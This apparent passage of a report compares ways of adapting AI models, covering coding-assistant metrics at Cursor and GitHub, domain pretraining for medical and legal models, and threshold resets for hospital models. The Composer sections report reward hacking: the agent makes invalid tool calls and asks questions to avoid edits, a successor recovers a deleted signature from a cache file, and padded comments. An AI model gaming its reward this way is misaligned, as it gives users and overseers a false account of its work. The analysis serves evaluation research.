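| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accept rate | 30% (assumed) | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Not accepted | 700 | 487 |

Nearly all of the gain is the 30% fall in unwanted suggestions, shown in the last row. The fall would be 27% if the starting accept rate were 20% rather than 30%, and 43% if it were 50%. Accepted suggestions rise by 1% whatever the starting rate. If the 28% were percentage points, the accept rate would have risen from 30% to 58%, and accepted suggestions by half.

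Removing almost a third of the interruptions without losing accepted suggestions helps programmers concentrate. But it is weak evidence that the model writes better code, because better timing could produce the same numbers. Jain gives no error range and does not say whether Cursor compared the two models in a randomised test.

A filter can do much of this without retraining the model. Mozannar and colleagues used logs from 535 Microsoft programmers to simulate a filter that hides suggestions programmers are likely to reject. In one setting it hid 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers would have rejected 94.7% of those. Programmers had accepted 22.5% of everything shown, so out of every 1,000 suggestions the filter would leave 747, with about 212 accepted instead of 225. That raises the accept rate by 26% in relative terms, close to Tab's 28%, but loses 6% of the accepted suggestions. The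 comparison is rough because Tab already had a confidence check, which may have captured the easy gains. Still, it makes sense to try a filter first because it is easier to undo than retraining.

A more aggressive setting shows how misleading the accept rate can be. It hid 52.9% of suggestions, of which 91.3% would have been rejected. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the accept rate would rise to 45.6%. They expect this to be an overestimate, and it is, because their formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions when the wrongly hidden ones are 4.6% of all suggestions. Programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they wanted, even though the corrected accept rate rises from 22.5% to 38%.

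GitHub's results for a similar product show the same pattern. Copilot's next edit suggestions predict a programmer's next change, and GitHub used A/B tests to compare three releases with the version in use at the time. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that GitHub's figures are relative changes.

| Release | Rate of showing suggestions | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied change in accepted suggestions |
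|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The April release is the most impressive, although its acceptance rate rose the least. It made more suggestions and people accepted a larger share of them, which is hard to explain by better timing alone. GitHub made the May model less eager after developers complained about too many suggestions. By November, the acceptance rate had risen the most, but the number of accepted suggestions had probably fallen slightly. GitHub had also rejected nearly thirty other candidates before that release, and choosing the best performer from many noisy tests tends to overstate how much better it is.

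### Finished code was the wrong training data

GitHub's first model for next edit suggestions did worse than a general-purpose language model. GitHub had trained it on internal pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing.

Pull requests contain real programmers' edits, but they are incomplete as operational data because they show only the final state of the work. They leave out abandoned edits and the order in which changes happened, and they contain almost no examples where the right action is to leave the code alone. GitHub then trained on editing sessions recorded from internal volunteers, which produced its first model to beat the general-purpose ones. A smaller set of high-quality edits also worked better than a larger, less carefully chosen one.

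Later versions added reinforcement learning, with a large language model as the grader instead of live users. This let GitHub train on code for which nobody had recorded the correct next edit. Because the reward came from the grading model, the user reactions in the table above are a more independent check on these versions than user reactions are on Tab.

### What acceptance rewards

A programmer is more likely to accept the first line of a good solution than the whole solution. If each of five lines independently has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. A model trained only for acceptance could therefore learn to offer short, safe fragments.

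Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts acceptance from the code and the suggestion. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and checked which version the model rated most likely to be accepted. When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the length of the top-rated version varied widely. When the prompt also included at least one line of the solution, the top-rated version fell within the first fifth of the remaining text for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that some of this preference for short suggestions could come from the model's training data, because it was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

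GitHub's *The road to better completions* similarly explains that the company originally designed Copilot to achieve the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that stays in the programmer's code. A new completion model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

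Counting characters removes the advantage of tiny suggestions but encourages long ones. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions, and the model filled them with unnecessary comments, which GitHub then penalised. GitHub does not say which part of the reward caused the problem, but comments are an easy way to add text without breaking a program.

The new model also responded 35% faster, so part of the higher acceptance may be due to speed. A suggestion that arrives sooner is more likely to appear before the programmer has typed past it. GitHub doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of the model's other changes.

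Rejections are even harder to interpret than acceptances. Copilot's logs record a rejection when the programmer keeps typing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore counts good code as rejected when a user stops to answer the phone, or reads the suggestion, learns from it, and types a slightly different version.

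Acceptance also depends heavily on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier experiment, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers label their activity at each suggestion, such as thinking or checking documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. Editors don't normally have this information, so training treats a lot of variation in people's attention as variation in the quality of suggestions.

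### Updating a coding agent every five hours

Composer works on larger tasks than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project, and its user replies in ordinary language. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated programming environments. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving instructions is much harder, so in March 2026 Cursor described a further training stage with real users.

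*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights and runs tests to catch anything that has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. The short cycle keeps the data close to what the current model would produce, which matters for the same reason as with Tab. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say each update needs a great deal of data.

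They report these A/B results for Composer 1.5, served through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses a model for the user:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor does not specify whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. Latency is a length of time, so its figure must be relative, and the other two probably are as well. The distinction matters most for follow-ups. If we assume that 10% of responses originally drew a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would prevent about 3 per 1,000 responses, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would prevent about 31. Cursor does not give the actual starting rates, sample sizes or error ranges.

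A company with enough traffic can measure changes this small. At the same assumed rate, an A/B test would need about 140,000 independent responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the relative fall at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if many responses came from the same people. Cursor could plausibly collect that many responses, but most organisations fine-tuning a model for their own staff could not.

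Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two ways Cursor measures how well its agent serves users. The first, called the Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign and pasting in an error report as a bad one. Heule and Katz don't report how often the model's judgement agrees with a person's.

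An earlier Cursor experiment gives some idea of how large Composer's gains are. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Naman Jain, 2025) describes an A/B test in which both groups used the same model, but only one group's agent could search code by meaning as well as by exact text. The search tool raised code retention by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Without it, dissatisfied follow-ups were 2.2% more common. Training on live feedback therefore seems to have raised overall retention much more than adding the search tool did, but it reduced dissatisfaction only moderately more. The two tests took place at different times with different models, so small differences between them mean little.

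### How zero became the best available score

Both reward hacks that Jackson and colleagues describe arose because Composer could avoid a bad score by doing something the reward didn't count.

The first involved the function calls that Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so these calls carried no penalty, even on hard tasks where an ordinary attempt was likely to earn a negative reward. Training therefore made failed ordinary attempts less likely without discouraging invalid calls, which became a growing share of Composer's behavior on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

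The second hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, so a reply that asked a clarifying question instead of editing contained no code to penalise. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Because of a quirk in the reward, nothing pushed the model back towards editing, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It presumably didn't just penalise questions because asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the new formula.

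Tab's reward has the same structure by design. Showing nothing earns zero, so Tab shows nothing when a suggestion would probably earn less. Programmers want this from autocomplete, but a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed, so a reward of zero for not trying is far too high.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users object when the system stops being useful. This is partly right, since simulated training has no users to object. In simulated training, Composer's successor recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. But users' objections can correct the reward only if they reach the training data, and in the first Composer hack, Cursor's data pipeline discarded the examples users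 would have objected to. Customers also had to put up with the faulty behaviour until it was fixed, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how long that took.

### Whether accepted code is correct

People accept some code that is wrong and reject some that is right. If a share *c* of suggestions is correct, and programmers accept correct ones with probability *a*₁ and incorrect ones with probability *a*₂, the accept rate is

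*A* = *c* · *a*₁ + (1 − *c*) · *a*₂

Suppose 60% of a code editor's suggestions are correct, and programmers accept 50% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. The accept rate is 38%. It rises to 41% if the model improves so that 70% of its suggestions are correct, but also if the model gets no better and its mistakes become convincing enough that programmers accept 27.5% of them. The editor's logs look the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning on acceptance rewards both changes, and there is no reason to expect it to produce only the first.

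Retention is a better measure because it allows time for the program to crash or a test to fail. But some bugs take weeks to appear, which is too long for a five-hour training cycle. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security hole that nobody notices will count as a success in the training data, and rolling back the model later won't remove it from the customer's code. Conversely, programmers delete plenty of correct code because their plans change.

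The A/B results also share a weakness with the reward, because Cursor trained Composer on user reactions and then reported user reactions as evidence that the training had worked. The improvement may well be real, since live users did keep more edits. An independent test of correctness would be better evidence of reliability, and both GitHub and Cursor already have one. GitHub runs suggestions in repositories with good test coverage and checks whether the code builds and passes. Cursor runs each new Composer version on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, before release. But Jackson and colleagues give no CursorBench scores from before and after live training. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) proposes training a model to predict user satisfaction so that companies need fewer ratings, though this wouldn't test whether the code is correct.

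Published CursorBench scores show a large gain from Cursor's other training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued pretraining the open model Kimi K2.5 on code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions designed to resemble real use. Accuracy on CursorBench rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's setup and 73.0% in its developer's. The gain was much larger on the test that most resembles Cursor's product. This may be partly because Cursor designed both the training and the test, but the tasks also differ in ways that matter to users. The typical CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the public tests, and CursorBench's instructions are much shorter and vaguer.

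A good test can still miss slow deterioration when a model changes several times a day. If Cursor compares each version only with the one before, a loss of 0.1 percentage points per update would be too small to notice, but with an update every five hours, the losses would add up to more than three points in a week. Comparing every version with a fixed older one would catch this. To find out whether live training improves correctness, Cursor could also have reviewers examine a few hundred edits that users kept from each side of an A/B test, without knowing which model wrote them. This would be slower and more expensive than counting keypresses, but Cursor would only need to do it occasionally.

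## Training on domain text in medicine, law and private software

Few organisations have as many logged requests as Cursor, but many have a lot of text from their field, such as medical papers, court rulings or source code. They can use this text for continued pretraining, because next-word prediction doesn't require approved answers or scores. But the text can be very different from the requests people make in that field. A cardiology journal with many pages on heart failure contains almost nothing like a nurse's question about which of two conflicting notes to believe.

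Developers often judge this training by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives the text's actual tokens the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *q*₁ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *n*]

*Mecellem Models* (2026) reports that training two small models on Turkish legal text lowered their perplexity to 5.24 and 4.88. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The models became better at predicting Turkish legal documents, but they could still misread a client's question.

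### Text from the field and text from the task

In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues made the best-known case for adapting models to a field. They tested RoBERTa, an earlier and much smaller kind of language model than today's, on two classification tasks in each of four fields. They continued its pretraining either on a large collection of text from the field, such as 47 GB of biomedical papers, or on only the unlabelled text of the task's training examples. They then trained every version on the labelled examples and scored it by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds.

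| Field | Task | No extra pretraining | Field text | Task text | Field, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Biomedicine | Roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Computer science | Purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Computer science | Relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
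| News | Partisanship | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News | Topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Reviews | Helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Reviews | Sentiment | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Training on text from the field improved results on seven of the eight tasks. Training on text from the task itself improved results on all eight and beat field text on five, although several of these differences are tiny. The largest gain, on the citation task, was measured on only 139 test examples.

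Extra pretraining on text from the right field can still make a model worse at a task. Gururangan and colleagues pretrained a model on text from one biomedical task, involving abstracts, and then used it for another, involving chemical–protein relations. It scored 80.4, which is lower than with no extra pretraining.

Another experiment in the same paper simulated a team with only 500 labelled sentences from abstracts but many unlabelled ones. Pretraining on 27 MB of those unlabelled sentences scored 83.4, compared with 82.5 for the 47 GB of biomedical papers. An operator's request logs also come from the task itself, so they may be more useful than a far larger collection of domain text, even if nobody has marked which answers were good.

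### Medical models against the models they came from

Later language models were trained on much more text than RoBERTa was, and that text may already have included much of a field's public literature. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that almost all the medical models they tested had been trained mainly on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers that common pretraining collections often include.

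The study compared seven medical language models with their own base models on 13 multiple-choice medical question sets. For each model, the researchers tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples, and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, and counted a win or loss only if that interval excluded zero.

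With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. BioMistral-7B did best, winning on 46.2% of the question sets and losing on none, but its base model was weak. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on 92.3%.

Many of the losses seem to have come from how the models wrote their answers. Jeong and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model repeated the list of choices or picked several. When they restricted the output to a single letter, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while wins stayed about the same at 11.2%. Medical pretraining had probably harmed the models' ability to answer in the required form more than it harmed their medical knowledge. A hospital would still see these answers as failures, but restricting the output is much cheaper than retraining.

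The study covers exam-style questions, so medical pretraining could still help with other tasks, such as summarising a patient's record. But the study is strong evidence against assuming that a medical model is better than its base model.

### How a prompt creates an apparent gain

Let *M*(*p*) be the medical model's accuracy with prompt *p*, and *B*(*p*) the base model's. If *p* is the best prompt for the medical model and *q* is the best for the base model, the fair measure of the gain is *M*(*p*) − *B*(*q*). Someone who tunes the prompt only for the medical model measures

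*M*(*p*) − *B*(*p*) = [*M*(*p*) − *B*(*q*)] + [*B*(*q*) − *B*(*p*)]

The second bracket measures how much the base model loses by using another model's prompt. This loss cannot be negative, so it can only inflate the result.

Suppose a medical model and its base model both average 60% accuracy across eleven prompt formats. Each model's accuracy varies between formats with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a format that suits one model is no more likely to suit the other. The medical model's best format will be about 1.6 standard deviations above its average, so it scores about 63%. The base model scores 60% on average with that format. Comparing the two models on this format makes the medical training appear to add three points even though it had no effect.

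Jeong and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. Without worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of fair comparisons. They won 70.5% when only they had tuned prompts and any difference in accuracy counted as a win. Part of that rise comes from removing ties, since two equally good models would then each win about half the time.

Companies can easily make this mistake with their own models. Engineers may spend weeks adjusting the prompt for a newly tuned model, then use that same prompt to test the base model for comparison. If they spent as much effort adjusting a prompt for the base model, they might not need the tuned one, and a prompt change is much easier to undo than fine-tuning.

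### What later studies add

*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of clinical jargon, suggests that medical training helps less when the base model is stronger. The medical model Clinical Camel 70B scored 0.80, compared with 0.73 for its Llama 2 base, while medical models built on the newer Llama 3 scored almost the same as their bases. The newer medical models were also trained differently, so the stronger base may not fully explain the smaller difference.

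*BRIDGE* (2025) tests 95 models on text from real clinical practice and finds no overall advantage for medical models. The best medical model, MedGemma-27B, came 14th, ahead of several larger general-purpose models. The ranking mixes models of different sizes and origins, so it helps a hospital choose a model but doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

The kind of medical text also matters. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) compares textbook-style material with clinical text, using the same number of training tokens for each mixture. The best mixture depended on the task, and a modest share of clinical text produced most of the gain on tasks based on health records. Gururangan and colleagues found something similar with much older models.

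Developers also have to preserve the base model's existing abilities. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports difficulty in improving the medical ability of well-trained models through further pretraining without sacrificing general ability. A common precaution is to mix in general text. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model trained on a mixture of 80% general text and 20% legal text.

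Results from Thai law show that fine-tuning can make a model much worse. *NitiBench+* (2026) compares several fine-tuned models with their bases, including some that can search legal documents before answering. OpenThai 2.0 Legal scored below its base on every reported measure. Its score with retrieval fell from 1.45 to 0.87, and its average number of searches fell from 2.9 to zero. Another legal model, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, made 5.8 more searches than its base and gained 0.63 with retrieval, although it scored slightly lower without documents. For a legal assistant, continuing to search may matter more than memorising additional law.

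### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Another risk of supervised fine-tuning is that approved answers containing facts the model has never learned may teach it to give confident answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is located.

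They first sampled 170 answers to each question, using different worked examples and some randomness. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had become worse. Gekhman and colleagues fitted this relationship:

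accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the examples are unknown, a model that learns only the known half should score 40.6%, while one that learns everything should score 36.4%. The measured scores were somewhat higher but fell by the same 4.2 points, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

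The damage was far worse when every training example was unknown to the model. Accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning was 95.6% with early stopping but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Stopping early or removing unknown facts avoids most of this. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 refusals, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for ordinary fine-tuning. A company would probably prefer more refusals and fewer wrong answers for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not where mistakes do little harm.

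Gekhman and colleagues cite a multiple-choice study by Ren and colleagues that supports their finding. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later work suggesting that the effect arises because newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also notes that earlier experiments mostly mixed different types of knowledge and had models answer without documents. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and only short answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other models or longer answers. Their result also doesn't rule out adding knowledge through training, because repeating a few thousand question-and-answer pairs 50 times is very different from continued pretraining on billions of words that explain the same subject in many ways.

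### When retrieval is enough

For facts that change, such as a refund window, retrieval is usually the better choice. For stable facts, the choice depends on why the system fails. If retrieval finds the right document with probability *r*, the model answers correctly with it with probability *a*, and it answers correctly without it with probability *b*, the success rate is

*S* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

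Suppose retrieval finds the right page 90% of the time, and the model uses that page correctly 40% of the time and never succeeds without it. The model then succeeds 36% of the time. Perfect retrieval would raise that only to 40%, while training that doubled the model's ability to use the page would raise it to 72%. Engineers can tell which problem they have by giving the model the right page. If it succeeds, the search needs fixing.

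C3 AI, a business software company, describes a case in which finding documents was not enough. Its applications use the C3 AI Type System, a private programming language absent from public training data. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) tested several approaches on 97 coding tasks. Each task required the model to complete an empty function, and automated tests checked the result.

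| System | Tasks passed | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general models with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| The same models as agents with C3's tools and instructions | 60–61% | About 2 minutes |
| Narwhal, C3's fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters | 74% | Under 1 second |

C3 built Narwhal by continuing to pretrain an open model on its own private code, then using reinforcement learning. Agents with the right tools reached 60% without any change to the weights, which is most of the gain from 11% to 74%. Agents might be good enough for an overnight coding job, which can wait two minutes. That is too long for a programmer who expects suggestions while typing, so the case for training is much stronger there.

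The accuracy gap between Narwhal and the agents is about 14 tasks. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 27 percentage points. All the systems attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison could narrow that range. A bigger concern is that Narwhal learned from C3's code, and Delgoshaie and colleagues don't say whether they removed the tested functions from that code before training. They also compare Narwhal with other companies' models rather than with its own base model using the same tools, which is the comparison Jeong and colleagues would want.

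Reinforcement learning brought C3's training closer to real requests: the team collected questions that Narwhal had answered badly in use and had a language model grade new attempts against a detailed rubric. Performance on separate questions rose from 65% to 83%, and the coding score rose by 6 to 8 points. The coding gain is encouraging because it was measured by automated tests rather than by the grading model. C3 doesn't report the training cost in dollars, but it does report that Narwhal runs on a single GPU.

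Salesforce, by contrast, replaced the fine-tuned models in a tool that turns written descriptions into business automations. According to Salesforce's *How Agentforce Achieved Accurate Flow Generation*, the models struggled with customers' own additions, retraining risked breaking things that worked, and engineers couldn't tell whether a failure came from the plan or the final code. The replacement works in several stages and can write only in a restricted language. Private software is therefore not always a reason to train, especially if a company can simplify the format. An operator can also combine approaches, as in a document-extraction agent discussed later that uses both retrieval and an adapter.

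### Thomson Reuters' legal model

Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw and sells CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Lorica (*What I learned from companies training their own models*, 2026) that the company began with commercial models and simple LoRA tuning. Performance improved on the tasks it trained for but got worse on others. Lorica gives no figures for either change.

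The company then built a legal model called Thomson from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model. It updated all the weights, first through continued pretraining on a mixture of 200 billion tokens, then through training on preferences and reinforcement learning. After each stage, engineers checked the model's general abilities with shortened versions of public tests. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) explains that the company was particularly worried about instruction following, because legal work has to fit a format, a jurisdiction and a client's preferences.

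*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the original model, the finished model, and an intermediate model called Snowdon. Developers had used training to change Snowdon's political and other values before the legal training began.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
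| Legal research with search tools | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Thomson beat its base model on all ten legal tests in the average, although the Harvey benchmark alone accounts for almost a third of the gain. Factuality and robustness fell, as did coding, which Chen and colleagues describe as the only area with mild forgetting. The intermediate scores suggest that legal training didn't cause the factuality and robustness losses, because they appeared in Snowdon and later training partly reversed them. The instruction-following result may be slightly inflated, because the team used the same two public tests to monitor training.

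Thomson Reuters has also argued for training over retrieval. Artificial Lawyer's *TR Launches Thomson 1.0* (2026) quotes the claim that proprietary training "produces gains that content access alone does not". In one result that Kardos-Nyheim presents, Thomson 1.0 scored 0.83 for claims whose citations held up when checked, while two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. However, Thomson 1.0 had access to Westlaw and Practical Law while the others had the open web, so better sources could explain the entire difference.

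The legal research row in the table is a fairer test because every model had the same tools. Thomson beat its base model by only 1.6 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Thomson, at 90.8. So training seems to have added little to legal research once the tools were equal. It added much more on the Harvey benchmark, but that comparison can't separate the effect of reading legal text from that of the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed. T-Tech's comparison of training with and without internal data tested the effect of domain data more directly, though it had problems.

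Chen and colleagues put the final training run at under $450,000, about 1% of the total development cost of about $40 million, which includes staff, experts and earlier experiments. Lorica reports a core team of roughly 30 scientists and engineers, with more than 3,000 legal and tax experts elsewhere in the company. A law firm that budgets only for computing would greatly underestimate the cost of developing such a model.

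Hron told Lorica that even after this investment, Thomson handles only 5 to 10% of CoCounsel's inference, which means running models to answer requests. It is mainly used to review large collections of documents, such as contracts in a merger, and other companies' models handle most of the rest. This is a sensible use of a specialised model, because Thomson's weakness in coding matters little if it never receives coding requests. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) adds that Thomson is the default for the Tabular Analysis feature, but customers' administrators can switch to another model. If a firm finds Thomson unreliable on the firm's contracts, it can switch models for that feature without waiting for Thomson to be retrained.

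## Hospital prediction models adapted to a new hospital

Many of the AI models that hospitals use take a patient's measurements and produce one number, such as the probability of an infection. Staff act when that number passes a threshold. A hospital that buys such a model usually gets one trained on other hospitals' patients. It can use the model unchanged, move the threshold, or fine-tune the weights on its own records. Researchers can compare these options on the same task.

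Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, made that comparison using about 188,000 patient records from before and during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The records came from four NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. Emergency departments needed to know quickly which patients were infected, so the researchers trained a small neural network for each trust to predict infection from vital signs and routine blood tests.

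They then tested each network at the other three trusts in three ways: unchanged, with a threshold reset on local patients, and fine-tuned on half of the local training data with a new local threshold. They set every threshold to aim for a sensitivity of 0.85, meaning that the model flags 85% of the patients who have COVID-19. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model correctly clears.

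### Why a new threshold cannot improve the ranking

Researchers usually summarise such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it:

AUROC = P(score of infected patient > score of uninfected patient)

A tie counts as half. A model that scores patients at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every infected patient above every uninfected one gets 1.

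Suppose three infected patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four uninfected patients score 0.7, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. The infected patient has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible pairs of an infected and an uninfected patient, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the model catches two infected patients and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three but raises two false alarms. The AUROC is still 0.75 because the scores haven't changed.

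Fine-tuning changes the model's scores, so it can improve how the model ranks patients. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are infected.

| Version | Infected, flagged | Infected, missed | Uninfected, flagged | Uninfected, cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported model, unchanged | 65 | 35 | 90 | 810 | 65% | 90% |
| Same model, lower threshold | 85 | 15 | 240 | 660 | 85% | 73% |
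| Fine-tuned, with a new threshold | 85 | 15 | 72 | 828 | 85% | 92% |

The lower threshold finds 20 more infected patients but adds 150 false alarms. Fine-tuning finds the same 20 and removes some of the original false alarms. Whether it does this in practice depends on how much it improves the ranking, and the improvement in this example is very large.

### The threshold did most of the repair

Yang and colleagues measured much smaller improvements. In the table, each figure for an imported model is an average over the networks from the other three trusts.

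| Trust | Test patients (infected) | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUROC, unchanged or new threshold | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, trained only on local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 (2,012) | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 7,580 (384) | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 2,059 (91) | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
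| Bedfordshire | 236 (29) | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

At Portsmouth, the original models identified an average of about 258 of the 384 infected patients. A new threshold raised that to about 304, and fine-tuning added only three or four more. At Birmingham, the fine-tuned models identified slightly fewer infected patients than the original models with a new threshold. A hospital that only wanted to miss fewer cases could therefore have gained most or all of the benefit of fine-tuning by changing the threshold.

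Fine-tuning improved the ranking of patients at all four trusts, raising the AUROC by between 0.007 and 0.020, and Yang and colleagues found the overall gain statistically significant. The benefit should appear mainly as fewer false alarms. Their article presents specificity in a chart, but we can estimate it roughly from the AUROC. If scores among infected and uninfected patients both follow bell curves of equal width, Portsmouth's rise from 0.869 to 0.889 would lift specificity from about 77% to 81% when sensitivity is 80%, which means about 290 fewer false alarms among its 7,196 uninfected test patients. This is a useful gain if isolation beds are scarce, though it is much smaller than the one in the invented example.

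The new thresholds also missed their target at the two largest trusts, where sensitivity was about 0.80 instead of 0.85. Oxford had set its threshold on patients from before the pandemic and from its first wave, then tested it on the second wave. A threshold is also less reliable when it is set on a small sample. Bedfordshire had only 30 infected patients for setting its threshold, so a single patient moved the measured sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

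More than 95.9% of the patients each method cleared were uninfected, which is why Yang and colleagues describe all the methods as clinically effective. But at Birmingham, 95.6% of all test patients were uninfected, so a rule that cleared everyone would have done almost as well on this measure.

Applying a model "unchanged" still involved a mild form of local adaptation. The researchers assumed that a new hospital would have no access to the original training data, so they rescaled each trust's measurements using that trust's own averages and spread. A model that received raw local measurements might have done worse.

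The options also differ in what they require from the hospital. Resetting a threshold requires only the model's scores and some local patients with known outcomes. Fine-tuning also requires the model's weights, which a supplier may refuse to share. Using the model unchanged requires no local cases, which mattered at the start of a pandemic. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with the unchanged model and adapting it as cases accumulate.

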